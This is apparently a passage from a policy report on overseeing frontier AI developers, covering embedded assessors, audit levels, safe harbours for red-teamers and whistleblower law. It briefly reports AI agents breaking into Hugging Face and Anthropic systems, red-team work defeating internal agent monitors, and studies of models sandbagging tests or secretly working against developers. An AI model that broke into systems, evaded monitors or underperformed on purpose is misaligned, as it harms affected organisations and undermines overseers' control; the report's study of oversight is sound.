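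The two approaches could work in sequence, and California may be moving from one towards the other. The November proposals would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and allow officials to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The September order also suggested placing outside verifiers inside developers' laboratories, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported. These ideas go well beyond collecting reports, but private organisations would do most of the daily checking, and the state would still need enough experts of its own to know when they were wrong.

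The careers of the people behind *Trust but Verify* show how small the pool of such experts is. One member of its writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but governments and developers are recruiting from the same group.

### How many officials a resident team would need

A team of officials who worked inside each large developer every day could be fairly small. The hours per task in the estimate below are guesses. The estimate assumes that each official has 1,600 hours a year for inspection, after leave, training and paperwork, and that a developer releases six important models or updates a year. It also uses the 80 incidents that California alleges for OpenAI, though other developers may have fewer.

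| Work at one developer | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily presence: attending meetings, talking to staff, reading internal alerts | Two people, full time | 3,200 |
| Checking that the company ran the tests it promised | Six releases, 400 hours each | 2,400 |
| Repeating a sample of those tests | Six releases, 400 hours each | 2,400 |
| Following up incidents and tips | 80 cases, 20 hours each | 1,600 |
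| Reviewing security and what internal AI agents have permission to do | Four reviews, 400 hours each | 1,600 |
| Total | | 11,200 |

At seven full-time resident officials per developer, five developers would require 35. These officials would also need lawyers, managers and specialists in fields such as biology, who could work across all five companies. Adding one of these shared staff for every two residents would bring the total to about 53.

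About 34 people would be enough if everything except the daily presence took half as long, and 90 would be needed if it took twice as long. Covering ten developers instead of five, with the original hours, would take 105. So under a fairly wide range of assumptions, the work needs between a few dozen and about a hundred people, which a large government could hire. The EU's AI safety unit already has more than 40 people, although they have other duties and no right to work inside a developer.

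Based on the British institute's budget, 53 officials would cost roughly £35 million a year, or £7 million per developer. The institute's £66 million budget works out to £660,000 for each of 100 technical staff, which also covers computing, research and support staff. The true cost could be lower, because the institute has more than 100 technical staff and does a lot of research that inspectors wouldn't need to do.

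Finding qualified staff may be harder than funding their salaries. If one in five officials left each year, the government would need to find ten or eleven replacements who could tell a proper biological test from a poor one, and developers would be trying to hire most of the same people. Higher salaries would help, as would two-year postings for engineers, though an official who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to offend it.

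These numbers are for a single government. If the EU, California and New York each set up their own teams, they would need about 160 officials to watch the same five developers. One shared team would cost less and burden the companies less, but each government would have to trust the others with the companies' secrets and agree on who could order a company to stop a release.

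## Outside assessors and researchers: what they can see, and on whose terms

No government has officials stationed inside a frontier developer, but since October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR has had six employees working at Anthropic. A month later, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. Some of these assessors see more than any regulator has a right to see. But the company chooses whether to invite them and decides much of what they may examine and publish.

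### Five degrees of access

Anyone with an account can question a model and compare its answers with what the company has published. That was enough to expose Grok's sexualised images. But a user who asks about dangerous viruses and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the information or a filter is blocking it. The public also has no access to models that a company uses only internally.

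Special test access removes some of these obstacles. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it let METR test the finished model, a "railfree" version, and a version that displayed its raw written reasoning, according to the summary METR (2026) published in June. Testers with this access can find dangerous abilities that ordinary users never see. They still wouldn't discover that the developer in the earlier example had skipped the biological test, because running the test themselves wouldn't show whether the developer had run it. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its summary.

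Assessors can learn more about how a company behaves from its internal documents. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR (2026) publicly found that the report did not support its own conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the text. An assessor who reads test logs as well as reports could discover a skipped test. But documents are less useful for finding what nobody wrote down, and the company chooses which ones to hand over.

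Some assessors can also study a model's internals, meaning its weights and the calculations it performs as it answers. They can look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. This would make it harder to cheat on tests of an AI model the way Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. But studying the finished model would not show why the safety team had skipped a test, or who knew about it.

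Employee-like access also lets assessors attend meetings, read internal messages and talk with staff. They might hear an engineer mention that the team ran out of time, and many employees learn such things the same way. People determined to hide a violation could still keep it from an assessor, as they would from most of their colleagues.

Even short visits can reveal faults that nobody outside the company could find. In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's equivalent, with a similar result, according to METR's *Updates*.

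### How much deception an audit can withstand

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. At the two lower levels, auditors can find honest mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit could find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
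| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, some internal information, the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
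| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, internal safety communications, anything else the auditor asks for | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Computing hardware, tamper-evident logs, premises at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

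A level 1 auditor would read the developer's statement that it had assessed biological risk and largely accept it. A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to confirm that it ran them as described. If the developer had skipped one of the 20 tests its framework promised and the auditor picked five at random, the auditor would have a 25% chance of picking the skipped test, and interviews would improve the odds of discovering the omission.

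Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if companies and funders invested heavily. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand. But these organisations have more experience than almost anyone of what developers withhold.

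The paper also warns that auditors can correctly assess the systems they examine and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. A developer has many models, each in several versions, and the public product may be the best controlled of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's product safeguards, so even a flawless audit of ChatGPT would have revealed little about them. An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter or gives a model a new tool.

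### METR's team at Anthropic

The six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

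Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but it says it will try to share details when a safety question justifies it. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see the team's work.

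If one of these six people learned of a skipped test, METR could probably publish that. This makes the arrangement much stronger than a typical pre-release test. It falls somewhere between assurance levels 2 and 3, because the assessors have broad and continuing access but not the authority to examine everything.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. So the specialists best able to judge the result of the biological test in the example have weaker publication rights than METR's generalists.

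Anthropic had to make concessions to reach these terms. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. The company compares the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners.

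### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements the company announced on 16 November give each organisation a specific project:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
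- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are useful, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor would therefore have no particular reason to look for the missing log of a biological test.

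The rules on talking to staff also make an accidental discovery less likely. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If any of the five employees who know about the skipped test lack approval, they could not tell an assessor without the company finding out. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, the group that traced OpenAI's agents to the German wiki, told the station that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

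OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a safeguard because a refusal would make OpenAI look bad, but readers would still not learn what the employee had said.

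Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October aren't neutral either, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, saw some of the company's negotiations with outside assessors. He recalls the assessors bargaining over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

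OpenAI answers that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Starting with narrow projects may be sensible, and Mowshowitz welcomes it as a first phase. But Altman's promise was about access, and OpenAI has not kept it.

### What METR found about the pace of Anthropic's research

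The best evidence of what deep access can reveal comes from a project METR began at Anthropic before the embedded team started. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which affects how long everyone else has to prepare for more dangerous models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

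METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on an index of many benchmarks, gave a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

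Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because it depends on models Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for an earlier period, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its best guess was slightly under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

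A figure of 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

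This was a disagreement about emphasis and judgement, and nobody has shown that Anthropic broke a law. But regulators who receive only published reports would miss this kind of difference between the two versions.

### Findings without the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its general conclusions and to say that Anthropic had removed important evidence. It also published a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. This is a serious limitation because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

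Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what is driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR is worried about. The argument is good but also convenient, because the same facts are commercially valuable.

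Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues the opposite, that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, before the assessment came out. She thinks the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too immature for evaluators to give only a verdict. Publishing the evidence, she argues, lets other scientists form their own views, lets competitors learn from one another's safety work, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring lenient evaluators. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

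These two positions conflict most when a fact is useful both for judging danger and for building a stronger model. The company could give the full evidence on such facts to officials bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues include something like this at level 3, where an oversight body receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The public would still have to trust somebody, but a second group that the company had not chosen could check METR's reasoning.

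In October 2025, after reading the full version of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance. Its complaint about redactions a year later is more credible because it does not always object to them.

### Can invited assessors replace a legal right of access?

Voluntary access has some advantages. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic employees about unreleased models when the European Commission had no right to interview anyone about a model. Companies can admit assessors within weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to decide what to require. Employees may also speak more openly to a fellow researcher than to an official who can fine their employer.

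The main weakness is that the companies most in need of scrutiny can refuse it. Suppose five developers commit 20 serious violations in a year, and one of them, which lets no assessors in, commits ten. If assessors find 60% of the violations at the other four, they find six of the 20, or 30%. The published results might look reassuring because they would come only from the better companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of agents used inside the companies. xAI did not take part, though that alone does not prove that it refused.

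Companies can also change their minds. Both companies' arrangements followed a summer of embarrassing break-ins by AI agents, and both connect the arrangements with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. A company might narrow the next agreement when the public loses interest or an assessor publishes something damaging, so an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR has shown some independence by publishing criticism of two Anthropic risk reports, but nobody knows what either side would do about a finding that could cost the company billions.

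Assessors also can't order a company to do anything. If METR discovered that a developer was about to release a dangerous model, it could warn the company and perhaps the public, depending on its agreement with the company. Only an official or a court could block the release, and few of them currently have clear authority to do so.

Relying on one organisation also has risks. METR says it works with several developers, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Its expertise explains this demand, but if METR misjudges a danger, companies and officials may repeat the mistake. It does not accept payment from developers and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has less reason than most auditors to please a client.

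Giving assessors deep access also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce this risk by having assessors work on company computers, as Anthropic does with METR's team.

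Voluntary access is a good way to learn what assessors need and which secrets they can safely handle, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty. A law could make the better voluntary terms a minimum for every large developer: private interviews with any employee, no company veto over findings, and full evidence for a regulator.

### Auditors that the law requires

Illinois has gone further in this direction than any other US state. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those developers will then be unable to avoid scrutiny by not inviting outside assessors. How much the audits reveal will depend on the auditors' access, and with level 1 access they would mostly confirm that the paperwork exists.

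The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The idea comes partly from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Connecticut has already passed a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five such organisations. Their certification would help a developer defend itself in court but not shield it completely.

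Supporters of private verifiers argue that they understand the technology better than any agency, can update their standards as it changes, and stay efficient because they compete. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Competition could then favour the most lenient. If a state licensed five verifiers and four were strict, every developer could go to the fifth. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more honestly once polluters no longer chose or paid them, which suggests that this worry is well founded.

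Under the bill, the government can revoke a bad verifier's licence. That would help only if officials can recognise a bad audit, and to do so they need to repeat some of the work themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, similar to the one that oversees US accounting firms, and would bar audited companies from paying for level 3 audits. The state could also collect the fees and assign the auditors, though it may have little choice because so few organisations are qualified.

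The essay's own alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer stands to lose its own money if it overlooks a danger, so it has a better reason to be strict than a verifier who earns a fee. This should work well for harms that are fairly frequent and small enough for insurers to cover, such as thefts by a company's AI agents.

Insurance works less well for the largest risks. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. Checks that cost $2 million a year and halve the risk would save society $50 million but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for them. An insurer also loses nothing when a developer skips a test and nobody is hurt. A legislature could require more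 cover, but insurers might not sell it. They have little experience to help them price such disasters, and some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

Insurance could therefore supplement audits but not replace them. Insurers would have a financial reason to demand good audits where potential losses are moderate, but the state would still have to deal with disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

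### Researchers whom nobody invited

The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents across the web needed no agreement with the company, and OpenAI had no right to redact their findings. But they were mostly reading public websites. Researchers who test a model's safeguards have to try to bypass them, which often breaks the terms of service, so the company can sue them or close their accounts in the middle of a study.

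Criminal law is a smaller threat in the United States than it used to be. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to access information do not break this law by obtaining it for an improper purpose. This makes it harder to prosecute someone only for violating terms of service. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with a biological weapon, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

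*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two kinds of protection for outside researchers. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and could, for example, let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies for this protection. The second promise may matter more, because a company can suspend an account immediately, without going to court.

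Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours if researchers follow established good practice and remain liable for real harm. But it is not settled who defines good practice, as a dispute in October 2026 showed. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

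Both companies had an interest in their own version of events. A start-up that sells security gains attention from a dramatic break-in, while a developer asking for the public's trust would rather call it minor. The break-in was useful to Anthropic's customers, who had reason to want the weakness fixed, but it also exposed some customers' details to strangers.

A safe harbour for everyone who claimed to be doing research would protect criminal hackers, while limiting it to people who obeyed the company's bug-bounty rules would let each developer decide which investigations are legal. A neutral standard could protect researchers who stopped once they had proved the weakness, copied no more data than they needed, and told the owner promptly. It would also have to deal with software suppliers and customers who never agreed to the test. Testing a public chatbot raises few of these problems, so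 legislators could protect that first.

A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment but gives them no new information. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets researchers apply to a national regulator for a very large online platform's internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. Their project must concern risks to the EU as a whole, and they must publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets. The Act also entitles researchers to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

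These rights apply to platforms and search engines, so they cover an AI model mainly where a company has built it into one of these services, as X has with Grok. A similar right for frontier models could let a university biosecurity laboratory apply for the logs of a developer's biological tests. The developer could ask to black out dangerous details, but a regulator would decide whether the laboratory got the logs.

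## Insiders: why they report or stay silent, and what the law protects

A university laboratory with a right to a developer's test logs would still have to know which logs to request. Employees often know, and some speak up. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that twenty House Democrats recounted this exchange in an October letter to OpenAI, citing the New York Times. The two employees had told the people who could have fixed the problem, but officials could have acted on the warning only if someone had also taken it outside the company, which is much riskier.

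### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at how people come to take that step. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a "no" for the lower end and as a "yes" for the upper end.

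| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | 90–93% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported first to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| Reported last to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

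At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Many went to more independent bodies after the first report achieved nothing. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. A company that wants to hear about problems first therefore has an opportunity to do so, but it may lose that opportunity by ignoring the first report.

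All 30 people reported successfully and became well known, which limits what the figures can show. Suppose 100 employees know about a danger. Ninety stay silent, 80 of them out of fear, and ten speak up, four of whom were also afraid. A study of only those ten would find that 40% were afraid, but the figure for all 100 is 84%. Anonymous whistleblowers also rarely become famous, so the 13% who were anonymous in this group is probably far too low a figure for whistleblowers in general. Nearly all 30 had moral motives, and only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them, but people who would have needed the money to come forward may have stayed quiet.

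### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 a technology news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source and suspected three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

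OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not published the details.

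The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says managers accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, later opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

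Nobody outside the company can tell from this which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company may find a real breach of its rules and still punish it more harshly because the employee is a troublesome critic.

The effect on other staff depends more on what they believe than on the truth. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since employees who don't know what they are allowed to say can avoid breaking the rules by saying nothing. If each of the five people who knew about the skipped biological test had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there would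 be a 41% chance that at least one did. Halving each person's chance would cut that to 23%.

Clearer rules would help whichever account is true. In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the letter in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that general statements of support for openness mean little, because OpenAI would make them whether or not it was sincere. Written rules are better evidence, because employees can compare them with what happens to colleagues who follow them.

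### Silence by contract

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms after the press reported them. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

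Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, tell this story to show that companies can silence people without dismissing them. They cite a finding by Congress's audit office that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. In finance, an SEC rule bans companies from imposing such agreements, even if they never enforce them, and one company paid an $18 million penalty for breaking it. AI developers face no equivalent rule covering safety reports in general.

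Private companies can also use shares to put pressure on staff. Employees can often sell their shares only when the company organises a sale, so a manager may be able to threaten a large part of someone's wealth without threatening their job.

### Who may report what, and to whom

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters more than any other. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that this law protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within the company. It covers employees in every job.

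SB 53 made this older law more useful, because skipping a promised test now violates state law. If any of the five people who knew about the skipped biological test reported it to the Attorney General and the company fired them for it, they would have a claim, provided they were employees and not contractors.

SB 53 also has its own whistleblower section, which covers some dangers even when no rule has been broken. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. LawAI criticised an early version of the bill for setting the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The legislature lowered the threshold to 50 but also removed protection for contractors, whom the early version had covered.

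Neither Californian law protects a report to a journalist or to an outside assessor such as METR. So even if everything the three OpenAI researchers say is true, their conversations with METR and Greenblatt were probably not protected. Their complaints to managers might have been protected if they concerned a violation of law or a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The updates address a common reason people stay silent, which is that they believe nobody will act. Anonymity is harder to guarantee. If five people know about a skipped test and one of them argued against skipping it, a manager can probably guess who reported it.

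Illinois and New York protect more kinds of report, because employees there may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. New York also covers former employees and individual contractors, and its Attorney General has an online portal for whistleblowers. The portal gives workers somewhere to send a report, but the law determines whether their employer may dismiss them for it.

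The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than any of the American laws, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without being strictly illegal. People may report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, they may go to the press. If an employer takes action against someone who reported, it has to prove that it had another reason. In November 2025 the AI Office opened its own reporting tool, which lets insiders answer follow-up questions anonymously. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but she would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

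### A dangerous but lawful shortcut

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers her company uses to test AI agents. She learns that the team has turned off monitoring during hacking tests to save time. The company's framework doesn't cover monitoring of such tests, so she has no reason to think that anyone has broken a law. She fears that an agent might get out and disrupt a hospital, which could endanger a dozen patients.

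California's general law does not protect her, because she is not reporting a violation. SB 53 does not protect her either, both because she isn't on the safety staff and because a dozen patients is well below the threshold. If she did the same job in Chicago or New York, she would have a good case, though a court might ask whether a danger that depends on an agent escaping is specific enough.

A colleague in Dublin could argue that the company had neglected its duty under the AI Act to reduce large-scale risks. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing, so he could not be sure he was reporting a breach.

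| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of any law | Not protected |
| California, SB 53 | Employees who manage the gravest risks | Breaches of SB 53; catastrophic dangers | Not protected |
| Illinois | All employees | Violations; substantial and specific dangers | Probably protected, if she worked there |
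| New York | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations; substantial and specific dangers | Probably protected, if she worked there |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of EU law or of its purpose | Uncertain, and only for a colleague in Europe |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law; security weaknesses; dangers the company has not dealt with properly | Probably protected |

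Trade secrets create a separate problem. Since 2016 federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer doesn't suspect a violation, so even in Chicago she would have to describe the danger without revealing how the company's systems work. She would be wise to consult a lawyer before writing anything down, and many people in her position would give up there.

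### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, double their lost pay and further compensation. They would have to show only that their report contributed to the employer's decision. This standard suits disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the company may have had more than one motive.

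In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several weaknesses. The bill covers a danger that breaks no law only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it, a condition that no other federal whistleblower law contains. The engineer's managers could promise a review of the monitoring, do nothing for months, and argue in court that they had responded. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who reported the skipped biological test as a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection, which may not help someone who works in another state.

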